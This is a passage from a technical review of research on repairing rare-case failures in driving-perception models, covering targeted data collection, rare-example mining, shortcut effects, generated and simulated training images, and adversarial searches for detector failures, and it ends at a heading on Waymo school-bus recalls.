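Diversity matters because nobody knows which condition will come next, and more varied training data is more likely to include something similar. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating each kind of alteration, rather than each image, as one training example for the task of coping with new alterations. By that count, the datasets are tiny. Many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic alterations, Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight versions of their photographs, and Alcorn and colleagues had a single object per class. It is unsurprising that a network failed to learn a general rule from so few examples, and the experiments do not rule out that it could learn one from thousands of conditions. The model pretrained on a huge, loosely labelled collection gives a reason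 to think it might, because it did about equally well on similar and dissimilar corruptions.

By the same count, a thousand photographs of one inflatable dinosaur costume are close to a single example, which is another reason to photograph many outfits, wearers and settings. A developer should also keep a few kinds of outfit out of training, because accuracy on those is the only direct evidence of how the detector will handle a costume that nobody has photographed.

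## Experiments that repair known failures with targeted data

In the collection loop, a developer starts with a few failures, finds more images like them, and retrains the model on those images. A few research teams have tested this loop, and in each case retraining improved accuracy on examples that were not among the added images.

### Images that resemble the failures

In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) started with photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had misclassified, from 160 classes that are difficult even for very accurate models. They used 1,031 of these failures, the *seed* images, to guide the search for new data, and kept another 719 to test the repair.

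1. They searched Flickr for the name of each class and its synonyms, which gave about 950,000 photographs. Nobody checked that a photograph showed the thing in the search term.
2. They removed photographs that were too similar to the seed or test images, so that the new network couldn't succeed by memorising near-copies.
3. For each seed image, they picked the 46 most similar photographs from the search results for its class. They measured similarity by the distance between the images' representations in another network, DINO.
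4. They trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet plus the 47,426 selected photographs.

The new network classified 29.6% of the held-out failures correctly. It did only a little better on the seed images, at 36.3%, so it still misclassified nearly two-thirds of the known failures after training on 46 lookalikes of each.

The old network scored 0% on the held-out failures only because the researchers had chosen images it got wrong. A second network trained on the same data would probably get some of them right by chance. For a fairer comparison, Singla and colleagues trained a network with the same number of photographs picked at random from the search results, and it scored 20.2%.

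Retraining also makes the network fail on some images it used to get right. The 719 held-out failures were all of the old network's errors on 1,668 test photographs, so readers can calculate from the published percentages how many images each new network fixed and how many it newly got wrong.

| Photographs added to ImageNet | Failures fixed | New failures | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,426 similar to the seed images | 213 | 97 | 116 |
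| 47,426 picked at random | 145 | 113 | 32 |
| All 952,022 | 166 | 217 | −51 |

The targeted photographs did far better than the random ones by this count, but the network still gained roughly one new failure for every two it lost. Some of these changes probably come from chance differences between training runs.

Adding every photograph lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs of the 160 classes from 62.9% to 49.2%, whereas adding only the selected photographs raised it to 64.6%. Singla and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong labels. They had kept the total weight of each class the same, so about 6,000 unchecked photographs per class received roughly four-fifths of the weight, leaving the rest for some 1,300 checked ones. The result suggests that unchecked labels can reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence about what a million correctly labelled photographs would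 do.

The search can return the wrong images in two ways. When the researchers searched the whole collection without using class names, a photograph of a king snake brought back similar scenes with no king snake. The search can also miss the setting. When they tested it on photographs labelled by both object and setting, such as snow or night, the closest matches shared the object far more often than the setting. A search that starts from a person in a dinosaur costume at night may therefore return mostly costumes in daylight.

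### Failures that people can name

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets a person direct the search for *topics*, groups of images that people can describe in words and on which a model often fails. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion. The user marks a few of the model's answers as right or wrong. The next search combines the words with the representations of up to three images, preferably failures, so the results move towards images the model is likely to get wrong. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggests further topics based on those that have already produced many failures.

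Forty people with training in machine learning each tried the tool for 15 to 20 minutes and found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a plain CLIP search. Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. A large classifier, ViT-H/14, tended to label a witch's hat as a "cauldron".

Domino, an automatic method, did much worse than AdaVision at finding groups of images on which a model fails. It clusters the model's errors and generates a caption for each cluster. Gao and colleagues collected new images to match each description from the two methods. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of the images for AdaVision's topics but only 7% to 9% of those for Domino's, even after the researchers had discarded the many Domino captions that made no sense or left out the object. The classifier got 90% of new images right for one coherent caption, which described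 a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, so a caption can describe a set of failures accurately without identifying their cause.

To repair the classifier, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 topics. The topics covered six objects, including bananas, brooms and lemons. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 images retrieved with generic phrases such as "an image of broom". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

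| Test images | Before | After 600 generic images | After 600 targeted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Images of the same topics from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| The same six objects in five other test collections | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| 19 control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| All of ImageNet | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

The control topics tested for side effects. For instance, training on witches riding brooms might stop the classifier from recognising a real cauldron, so one control topic was a witch with a cauldron. Accuracy on the control topics did not fall.

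Generic images also accounted for more than half of the improvement on the 30 topics. Choosing images based on known failures added another 8.7 points on those topics, but only 1.9 points on the same objects in the other collections, which include sketches and odd viewpoints. Targeting therefore helped mostly on the topics that people had found, and transfer was similarly narrow in most of the held-out experiments.

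Within those topics, 600 images cut the error rate by two-thirds, from 27.4% to 8.8%. In the Flickr experiment, 47,426 images reduced errors by 16%, from 719 to 603. ViT-H/14 was a much stronger model to begin with, and a person had checked each of the 600 images, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the larger improvement. The results do suggest that a small, checked set can help more than a large, unchecked one. Checking would take longer for a pedestrian detector, because someone has to draw the missing box as well as mark the answer wrong.

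### Rare objects and hard objects

A detector's prediction for a flatbed trailer may be uncertain because its training data contained few of them, in which case more examples should help. Its prediction for an ordinary car may be uncertain because a hedge hides most of the car. More examples of hidden cars won't help much, since the sensors don't supply enough information. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) call the first kind of object *rare* and the second *hard*, and they built a search method meant to return only rare objects. One of their examples of a rare object in a common class is a pedestrian in a Halloween costume. Their main experiments used vehicles recorded by lidar, a laser scanner that maps its surroundings as a cloud of points.

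They scored each detected object in two ways.

- *By density.* They trained a model to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of an object's representation *x*. The score is r = −log p(x), which is high for an object that has few others like it.
- *By disagreement.* They trained five detectors from different random starting points and computed the variance *v* of their confidence in the object. The score is r = h·v, where *h* is 1 if the object has more than 200 laser points and is less than 50 metres away, and 0 otherwise. Detectors disagree about both rare and hard objects, and *h* removes most of the hard ones.

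Large vehicles, over 7 metres in their longest dimension, served as a check on the selection methods, none of which was set up to look for them. They made up 2.6% of a random selection, 13.7% of a selection based on disagreement without the filter, and 24.6% with the filter. Density scoring raised their share to 30.6%, or 31.9% when combined with a filter for hard objects.

For the repair, the researchers began with human labels for a tenth of the recordings and treated the rest as unlabelled. They then chose 1,268 *tracks*, each a single vehicle followed through a recording, for people to label. These were about 3% of the remaining tracks, and software labelled the others. Average precision on large vehicles, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, rose from 43.6 to 57.1. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.2, so labelling 3% closed about four-fifths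 of the gap. Labelling 6% closed the remaining gap of about 3 points.

Jiang and colleagues also tried selecting tracks by the detector's mistakes, which they found using the true labels. This did not improve the detector, because the mistakes were mostly on hard objects. A collection loop that gathers everything the model gets wrong could waste much of its labelling budget on such objects. In the viewpoint experiments by Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, training on the classifier's worst errors worked best. Their drawings showed the whole object from an odd angle, so they contained the information the classifier needed to learn.

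Both scores work only if at least one detector finds the object. If all five miss a person in a dinosaur costume, each records a confidence of zero, so the variance is zero and the detectors appear to agree.

### Searching driving records for rare scenes

A developer who knows what she is looking for can search by description instead. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent eight months going through 423,798 images from 11 public driving datasets and marking 90 rare classes, including firefighters, wheelbarrows and pedestrians with sticks or crutches. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 (about 0.07%) of the 344,966 images released with labels, and some appear in fewer than 50.

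Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains still rarer scenes. Its 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in total, show situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that percentage refers to driving time, encountering 12 hours of such situations takes at least 40,000 hours of driving. Embacher and colleagues point out that Waymo filtered its recordings before choosing these scenes. A filter can overlook difficult cases, so their own annotators looked at every image.

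SearchAD then tested how well existing models could find the marked images. With a text query, the best model had an average *R-precision* of 17.9%. At that score, if 100 test images show a pedestrian on crutches, about 18 of the first 100 results would be right. A hundred images picked at random from the 78,832 in the test set would include about 0.1 correct ones on average. With five example photographs as the query, no model scored above 10.9%. Fine-tuning a weaker model on the SearchAD labels raised its score on text queries from 11.9% to 15.6%. Typical mistakes were returning ambulances for medical staff and dirty windscreens for fog.

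Finding 18 of 100 images may be enough for a repair, since Gao and colleagues used only 20 per topic. It is much less satisfactory for a test, because the search finds the images that its model already represents well, and the 82 it misses may include the strangest. A developer who tests her detector only on search results could conclude that it handles people on crutches when it handles only the easily recognised ones. The rarest classes also have few images to find. At the same rate, a search for a class with 30 images would return about five of them in its first 30 results.

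### Mobileye's choice of repeatable failures

Mobileye says that its Meteor tool runs most of this process automatically. The company's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a case in which the system failed to detect hazards on the road. Meteor attributed this to the system giving too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the surface. When the company's recordings contain too few examples of a failure, a simulator called Genario generates more.

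Meteor looks for failures that happen repeatedly, such as partly hidden pedestrians or unusual interactions in dense traffic. It does not pursue what Mobileye calls "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that are unlikely ever to recur. This is a reasonable way to spend a labelling budget, because training on a combination that never recurs helps only if it transfers to other cases. But it leaves part of the tail unaddressed, and Mobileye does not say how large that part is. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each kind occurs once in 100 billion miles, and nearly all of them would look like black swans in any existing fleet's data. Meteor could help with them only if many shared a cause that it could identify.

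Meteor checks each explanation against further scenes, which is sensible because Domino's captions often missed the cause. But the post has no figures for how many explanations pass that check or how much detection improves afterwards. Some of the failures it mentions may also involve scenes that are hard rather than rare. When a van hides most of a pedestrian, the image contains little information for detecting them, and adding similar scenes to the training data doesn't change that.

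### Repairs that cause other failures

A model can rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not always when the model is used. If most pedestrians in the data are on pavements in daylight, the model may treat both pavement and daylight as evidence of a person. Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another, as Alavi recounts in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). The effect is named after Whac-a-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up the next.

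Alavi explains it with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, and the model adds up the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts those that point away from it:

M = core + (shortcuts that agree) − (shortcuts that disagree).

The model is right if *M* is above zero. Suppose that a person's shape has a strength of 2, the pavement 3 and daylight 6 (these numbers are invented). A developer notices that the detector misses people at night, so she trains it to ignore the light.

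| Person's surroundings | *M* before the repair | *M* after |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement, day | 11 (found) | 5 (found) |
| Pavement, night | −1 (missed) | 5 (found) |
| Grass, day | 5 (found) | −1 (missed) |
| Grass, night | −7 (missed) | −1 (missed) |

The repair works for people on pavements at night, but the detector now misses people on grass by day, because daylight had been making up for the missing pavement. If the developer also removes the pavement shortcut, *M* is 2 in every case and the detector finds everyone. In this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-case accuracy, though it can make particular cases worse. The developer can stop once the core cue is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts together.

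Alavi assumes that a repair varies a shortcut at random in every training image and so removes it completely, but adding night photographs to an existing dataset only weakens the link between daylight and people. In a simulation that varied the shortcuts in half of the images, only 35% of the predicted new failures occurred, but the model still relied somewhat on the shortcuts the repair was supposed to remove. Deep networks trained on real photographs showed signs of the same effect.

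The developer in the example would not find the new failure if she tested only on night scenes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers usually check whether a model avoids the shortcuts they know about. Passing that check does not show that the model has learned the right features. Control topics like those of Gao and colleagues are a better test, but someone still has to guess where new failures might appear.

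Wrong labels can do similar harm. Alavi also studied edited images whose labels no longer matched because the edit had accidentally changed the object. In an extreme simulation with otherwise perfect data, one such image in 1,000 eventually drove worst-case accuracy to zero. Standard techniques that discourage a model from fitting every example exactly made it less sensitive to these errors. Real training data are never so clean, so one bad label would rarely have so large an effect. Still, the result is another reason to check the images a search returns before training on them.

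### The case against patching failures one by one

In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and three colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argue against the collection loop as companies usually run it. They call it a reactive flywheel because it waits for an error and then repairs that particular error. Their main example begins with a fatal crash in 2023, when a Tesla hit a parked fire engine. They infer from the absence of further reports that Tesla probably fixed this scenario. In 2025, in their account, the same system failed at a parked school bus with its lights on. They regard the two situations as functionally identical because both involve a public service vehicle stopped in traffic with pedestrians nearby.

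The example is weaker than it looks, partly because the fix is only inferred. Judging by its title, the news report cited for the school bus is about a Tesla that knocked down child-sized dummies in a test. The two reports' titles name different Tesla products, Autopilot and FSD. Hitting a parked fire engine is also a different error from hitting a child-sized figure near a bus.

Chang and colleagues support their argument with a mathematical model. There are *M* scenarios in which the system fails, divided equally into *K* groups with a common cause, and each round reveals one scenario at random. A reactive repair fixes that scenario with probability *p*_R. A proactive repair tries to fix its whole group and succeeds with probability *p*_P. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is then

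reactive: (M/p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

proactive: (K/p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Each formula is the coupon collector's sum divided by the probability that a repair works. With 1,000 scenarios in groups of ten, if a reactive repair works half the time and a proactive repair of a whole group works one time in ten, the reactive approach needs about 15,000 rounds and the proactive approach about 5,200. At that reactive success rate, the proactive approach needs fewer rounds as long as its repairs succeed more than about 3.5% of the time.

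Chang and colleagues propose finding the groups with a *test space*, a map of the conditions a system must handle. Developers would draw it up from written requirements, such as driving handbooks and safety guidelines, without waiting for failures. They would then locate each error on the map and improve how the system handles all the related conditions. A crash into a fire engine might lead them to work on yielding to public service vehicles and on driving in poor visibility. The researchers present this as a research programme and list six unsolved problems, including how to identify all the relevant conditions and how to represent them mathematically. They accept that quick patches make sense in an emergency, and that patching may be enough where failures are few or have little in common.

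Their model assumes that a reactive repair fixes exactly one scenario, while a successful group repair fixes every member of the group, including unobserved ones. The repair experiments fit neither assumption. Singla and colleagues used a reactive method, searching for lookalikes of particular failures, yet their network also improved on failures not used in the search. Gao and colleagues repaired whole topics, and the classifier still got 8.8% of new images wrong. Real repairs fall between these extremes, so the difference in speed is probably smaller than the formulas give.

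Groups drawn from a driving handbook also may not match the way a network fails. A driver should treat a fire engine and a school bus with the same caution, but the two look different. When Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on one model of a school bus and 29 other objects, it still failed on most views of other objects from the same classes, including a second school bus. A developer who adds pictures of fire engines and assumes the network can now handle all "public service vehicles" could be badly mistaken.

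The experiments support the advice to look for groups before an accident reveals them. AdaVision's users found the snow-covered stop signs by asking what might go wrong, with suggestions from a language model, and the failures they found were coherent enough to repair with 20 images each. But a developer who wants images of a condition that hasn't yet caused trouble must find them by description, and the SearchAD results show that the public search models still miss most of them.

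### New failures in each round

These repair studies do not measure the effect of many rounds of repair, so they cannot show whether repeated repair would eventually close the long tail. Gao and colleagues ran only one round and note that further rounds might bring more benefit. Singla and colleagues also made a single repair, and Jiang and colleagues varied the number of labels without starting again from the improved detector's new failures. Ruan and colleagues repeated their search against an improving classifier, but only for viewpoints of computer-drawn objects. If Koopman is right that early repairs deal with the most common edge cases, the first round should also help more than later ones.

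An experiment over many rounds of repair could measure directly whether the repairs reduce failures overall. After each round, researchers would test the new model on 10,000 fresh images not selected for difficulty and count its failures. They would spend the same amount on labels in every round. If the counts were 400, 200, 100 and 50, each round would be halving the remaining failures, and a few more rounds at that rate would make them very rare. Counts of 400, 300, 270 and 260 would mean that the team was still repairing cases but the model was hardly improving. Researchers could also record how many failures were of kinds that an earlier round had supposedly fixed, because failed repairs are a different problem from new kinds of failure.

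## Generated and simulated images of rare cases

A search can find only images that a camera has recorded, and the rarest conditions may have a handful or none. Image generators seem to offer a way around this. From one photograph of a person in a dinosaur costume, or from a written description, a developer can produce thousands of pictures with different wearers, streets, weather and camera angles. Researchers have measured gains from training on such pictures, though mostly for things that were rare in one dataset and common elsewhere.

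### From a description to a labelled image

The older route uses a *graphics engine*, the kind of software that draws video games.

1. An artist makes a three-dimensional model of the object, with joints so that it can move.
2. A program places the model in an artificial street or forest and chooses its pose, the position of the sun and the camera angle.
3. The engine calculates the colour of every pixel from the shapes, materials and light.
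4. The program reads the labels off the scene. It already knows which pixels belong to the object, so exact outlines cost nothing.

Simulated images can contain only what someone has modelled. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a collection of rare driving scenes that NVIDIA's software builds from text descriptions, using nine maps, eight pedestrian models and three pedestrian animations. This allows only 24 combinations of pedestrian and movement, however many videos the engine renders. A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, for example, can appear only if one of the eight models wears one.

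A *generative model* instead learns to make images from examples. Most current ones use diffusion, in which a network trains by learning to remove random noise added to captioned images. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used diffusion to make training images for a classifier.

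1. A language model lists the meanings of each class name, since "crane" can be a bird or a machine. CLIP then picks the meaning that best fits real photographs of the class.
2. The language model writes 600 descriptions of a photograph of the class, varying the foreground, background, lighting and camera angle.
3. A second set of prompts replaces the word "photograph" with one of 60 art styles.
4. The diffusion model draws the pictures, and the class named in the prompt becomes the label.

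A label taken from the prompt is correct only if the generated image matches the prompt. Training a detector also requires the location of each object, so generators for driving scenes often take object positions as an input. Other generators work from an example image, as in *One Image is All You Need* (2026), which starts from a single reference image and reports that detectors trained only on its output remain competitive with those trained on real data.

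### Rendered deer

Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, tested the first route on photographs from camera traps, which animals trigger by their movement or body heat. Of 13,553 training images from ten sites, only 44 showed deer. Other sites, where deer were common, supplied about 6,000 real deer photographs for validation and testing. The researchers pretrained their network on a version of ImageNet without animals so it could not learn about deer there.

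They then rendered deer in artificial forests. For night scenes, they fixed a spotlight to the simulated camera and put small reflective balls over the animals' eyes to imitate how eyes shine in a flash. The error rates below are calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

| Rendered deer added | Error on deer at new sites | Increase in error on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 78% | – |
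| 120 | about 56% | under 0.5% |
| 100,000 | about 48% | under 0.5% |
| 1.4 million | about 9% | 13% |

The first 120 pictures produced most of the improvement that 100,000 did. The next most common animal in the data, the opossum, had only 2,514 images, and by the last row the network had begun to label other animals as deer. Part of the gain in that row is the same trade-off as in the earlier example of dogs and kangaroos.

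Variety mattered here too. With the number of pictures fixed at 100,000, the network did best when the deer's pose, the lighting and the deer model all varied. Adding night scenes helped more than any other kind of variation, probably because about half of the real deer photographs were taken at night. Showing the network the 44 real photographs more often made it worse at new sites. But cutting out those 44 deer and pasting them onto pictures of empty forest helped a lot, and an equal mix of pasted and rendered deer reduced the error to 36%. Some of the empty-forest pictures came from the test sites, which may have made the test easier.

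At familiar sites, adding rendered deer made the network worse at recognising deer. Deer there return to the same spots, so the test photographs closely resembled the training photographs, and the network had done well by memorising the training set. Beery and colleagues think the rendered deer forced the network to learn a more varied representation of deer. The network's representations of rendered and real deer still formed almost separate groups. *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (2021) reports that making the rendered deer look more like photographs improved accuracy at both familiar and new sites.

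### Classes made rare on purpose

Yu and colleagues tested generated images on a reduced ImageNet, keeping 1,300 photographs of the most common class and steadily fewer of the others. They then added 2.4 million generated images, about 2,400 per class. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Photographs of the rarest class | Rare classes, before and after | Common classes, before and after |
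|---|---|---|
| 26 | 45.7 → 51.2 | 78.6 → 82.2 |
| 13 | 39.4 → 45.6 | 79.0 → 81.4 |
| 6 or 7 | 33.3 → 39.7 | 79.0 → 81.6 |

Across this network and a larger one, the rare classes gained 5 to 7 points. The common classes gained 2 to 4 points, so some of the benefit probably comes from having more varied pictures in general. The rare classes still scored 30 to 40 points lower than the common ones.

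In another of their tests, the network scored 47.8% with 100 real photographs per class. Adding generated pictures raised this to 61.0%, compared with 58.8% for 200 real photographs per class and no generated ones. About 2,400 generated pictures per class therefore helped slightly more than 100 extra photographs, which makes them useful when photographs are hard to get.

But the researchers had created the rarity themselves by deleting photographs. ImageNet's classes are mostly ordinary animals and objects, and many of them are common in the huge collection of web images used to train the generator. The experiment shows that a generator can pass on what it learned about things that were common in its own training data. Dinosaur costumes may be common there, since people post many Halloween pictures, but lorries lying across flooded roads are less likely to be.

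The art styles separately raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 25.0% to 32.6%. Half of the generated pictures imitated some art style, so the gain reflects something closer to training on the test condition than to transfer.

### Real photographs from the generator's own data

If a generator passes on what it learned from photographs, a developer could train on those photographs directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, made this comparison. They point to a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *W* be the world, *D* the generator's training data and *S* the pictures it generates. If the pictures depend on the world only through the training data, then

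I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generated pictures can't reveal more about the world than the training data did. The condition is not always met, because a prompt may contain knowledge from a person or a language model. The inequality also concerns only how much information the pictures contain, and a network may still learn more easily from well-chosen pictures than from a huge unsorted collection.

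Geng and colleagues made two training sets for each of five classification tasks. They made one by generating pictures of the classes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on the LAION-2B web collection, and the other by retrieving real pictures of the classes from LAION-2B. They filtered both sets in the same way and fine-tuned a CLIP model on each.

Generated pictures helped most in telling aircraft models apart. With 139,000 of them, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. Matching 15,000 real pictures took about 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated pictures to the full set of real ones reduced accuracy. Retrieved photographs did at least as well as generated pictures on all five tasks, and generated pictures made the model worse on some tasks.

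Generated pictures worked less well than real photographs for training partly because they got details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generator often drew a different arrangement. To separate such mistakes from blur and similar flaws, the researchers added noise to real photographs and had the generator remove it. At a medium noise level, the resulting pictures had the generator's blur and similar flaws but kept the correct engines. Training on them worked less well than training on the originals but much better than training on fully generated pictures, so both the wrong details and the blur-like flaws did harm.

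How this result applies to an edge case depends on where the case is rare. If the case is missing from a company's recordings but common on the web, the result favours collecting the web photographs. A generator might still be useful, because a snapshot of a child in costume on a doorstep doesn't show how the child would look from a moving car. A generator could combine the costume with the street view, but the classification tests did not examine this use.

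If the case is rare everywhere, retrieval finds little or nothing, so it is not a useful alternative to generation. But the generator also had few examples to learn from. Udandarao and colleagues found that image generators, like CLIP, do worse on concepts that are rare in their training data. The generator would have to compose the scene from parts it has learned. Geng and colleagues are optimistic about this and suggest generating combinations absent from the training data, but they left it for future work. They also tested only versions of Stable Diffusion, the one modern generator whose training data were public at the time. Newer generators may draw the engines correctly.

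### What driving simulators have shown

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents simulated encounters with an elephant, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a person dressed as a T-rex. A *world model* in this sense is a generative model that continues a scene over time and responds to what the car does. Waymo's model produces lidar data as well as camera images. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the weather or the road layout, describe a new scene in words, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

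Waymo can test a whole drive because its simulation is *closed-loop*, meaning that the scene responds to the simulated car. In a replayed recording, the other cars carry on as they did originally even if the simulated car brakes. Waymo says that closed-loop simulation reveals more edge cases, and that its software covers tens of billions of simulated miles.

Waymo says these simulations prepare its cars for rare events before they encounter them on the road, but its announcement contains no measurement of that benefit. To measure it, the company would have to train one version of its software with the simulated costumes and one without, then test both on real people in unfamiliar costumes. A simulated T-rex costume that looks convincing to a person may look quite different from a real one to a detector. The simulated lidar image of an elephant is even harder to check, because there may be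 no real recording to compare it with.

When Meteor finds an obstacle that Mobileye's system missed, the company's simulator, Genario, recreates it in other shapes, sizes and positions, then varies the light and weather. Mobileye says this extends real data rather than replacing it. The company gives no figure for how much either tool improves results on real failures.

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a driving world model to help a detector recognise trucks carrying trees. They first fine-tuned the model on a few real clips of such trucks. Adding 500 generated clips to 50,000 real ones raised the share of these trucks that the detector found from 1.0% to 69.7%. Its score on regular scenes barely changed, from 66.7 to 66.8.

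Among the studies here, this is the largest gain reported for generated images of a rare driving case, and it comes from the generator's own developers. The comparison can't separate the value of the generated clips from that of the few real ones behind them without another detector trained directly on the real clips. How much the gain means for real roads depends on whether the test trucks were filmed or generated, because the viewpoint training by Ruan and colleagues helped far less on real photographs than on drawings. The generator also needed real examples first, which a developer won't have for a truck that no camera has filmed.

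*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the apparent benefit of generated data in many earlier results came from longer training. Researchers had often trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with one trained on real data for half as long. When Zeng and colleagues gave the real-data detector the same total training, it scored 38.4 on a 100-point measure of detection, while detectors that also used data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

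Their own method inserts a three-dimensional model of an object into a recorded scene and has a generative model blend it in. The labels are accurate because the object's position is known exactly. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 in a short training run, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 in one twice as long. These scores are averages over ordinary scenes from the standard test set of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, so they are a poor measure of performance on rare cases. In the tree-truck test, the detector improved greatly on the rare case while its score on regular scenes barely changed.

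Other evidence is harder to apply to real roads. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's video generators for driving, reports better lane and object detection, especially in difficult scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) compares real and generated recordings as training data for rare events such as roadworks and uncommon vehicles, but tests the resulting driving software in a simulator. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that gains on generated scenes may not reduce risk on real roads, and that the field has no standard way to measure how much of the long tail generated data cover.

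### Finding cases that nobody listed

Someone at Waymo had to think of simulating the elephant. Generating thousands of variants of a known case gives the model more to learn from, but it reduces the missing mass only if the variants include, or transfer to, kinds that the data lack. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a developer who has seen 1,000 of them could render each in 1,000 ways and have a million new scenes, but 99% of the kinds would still be missing.

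Generation is better suited to rare combinations. If a developer has good models of the clothing, postures, weather and settings, she can render any combination of them without waiting for it to occur. Rendering the 9.8 million scenes in the earlier example would then mainly need computing time, and she could begin with a few dozen that together include every pair of values.

Software can also look for failures without a predefined list of cases. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) built a system that keeps an object unchanged and searches for surroundings in which a detector gets it wrong.

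1. A program outlines a car in a photograph and marks everything else for replacement.
2. A person writes a prompt for the new surroundings, such as an autumn road in fog.
3. The diffusion model starts from random noise, ε, and fills in the background.
4. The system measures the detector's error, *L*, on the emerging picture and adjusts the noise in the direction that increases it:

ε′ = ε + α · ∂L/∂ε,

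where α sets the size of the adjustment. This reverses ordinary training: the detector stays fixed, and the picture changes to increase the error.

About 6.6% of the generated images made the detector miss the object, mislabel it or report something that wasn't there. Fog and rain caused many of the misses. A less obvious cause of failure was part of the road being visible behind a car's roof, which led the detector to call the car a truck. The failures also tended to persist when the researchers changed the car's colour or turned the picture into a video.

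The search covers only a small part of what could go wrong. People chose the objects (a car, a truck and a drone) and wrote prompts for about ten conditions, including snow, glare and dust storms. Since the system changes only the surroundings, it could not have revealed that a detector misses people in dinosaur costumes. Some pictures also contained unnatural objects or road markings, and the failures they caused may never occur on a real road. Zarei and colleagues did not retrain the detector on the failures, so they did not measure whether doing so would help.

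They also asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to explain the detector's behaviour from a map of the image areas the detector had relied on. On car images where the detector had not failed, only about 17% of GPT-4o's judgements were right, because it kept suggesting errors that had not happened. An automatic loop that used such explanations unchecked would generate training data for imaginary faults.

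Mobileye's plan includes a check against this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe training as a game between the driving model, with adjustable connections θ, and an agent that looks for its worst scenario, *s*:

min_θ max_s E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

Here *G*(*s*) supplies retrieved or generated variants of the scenario, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and *ℓ* is the model's error on one of them. Averaging over many variants stops a single odd or mislabelled image from counting as a scenario. But the agent must name the scenario in words, which may be impossible when a failure depends on a subtle pattern of light and texture.

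People can find a network's failures without specifying them in advance. In *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022), one person drove through the driving simulator CARLA while seeing only the network's interpretation of the scene, which showed road, cars and pedestrians as coloured areas. A second person saw the normal picture and intervened when the driver was about to do something dangerous. With a deliberately undertrained network, the second person intervened every 3.3 kilometres on average. The researchers saved the last three seconds before each of 50 interventions involving pedestrians and replaced some of the original training data with these images.

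On 21 other critical scenes, the retrained network's overlap score for pedestrians rose from 0.460 to 0.568, where 1 means a perfect outline. A network trained on ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrian pixels reached 0.540, so roughly three-quarters of the gain came from training on more pedestrians. On ordinary scenes, that second network did slightly better, with 0.559 against 0.538. Both training and testing took place in CARLA, where the drivers could encounter only what its designers had thought to include.

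## What happened when robotaxi operators fixed known cases

Most of the repairs described so far were made in tests designed by the researchers, whereas robotaxi companies repair software that is already driving on public roads. In the United States, these companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which starts a *recall*. A robotaxi recall seldom requires a garage visit, because the company owns the cars and can update their software remotely. Waymo's recall reports, together with records from a Texas school district and California's motor vehicle department, show what happened after the company repaired several known faults.

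They also help distinguish failures of recognition from failures of decision. Training on more pictures of stop arms might help a car that doesn't register the stop arm on a school bus. It will do little for a car that registers the arm, stops, and then drives on too soon, because that car has made a bad decision and needs different rules or training on how to behave.

### School buses in Austin

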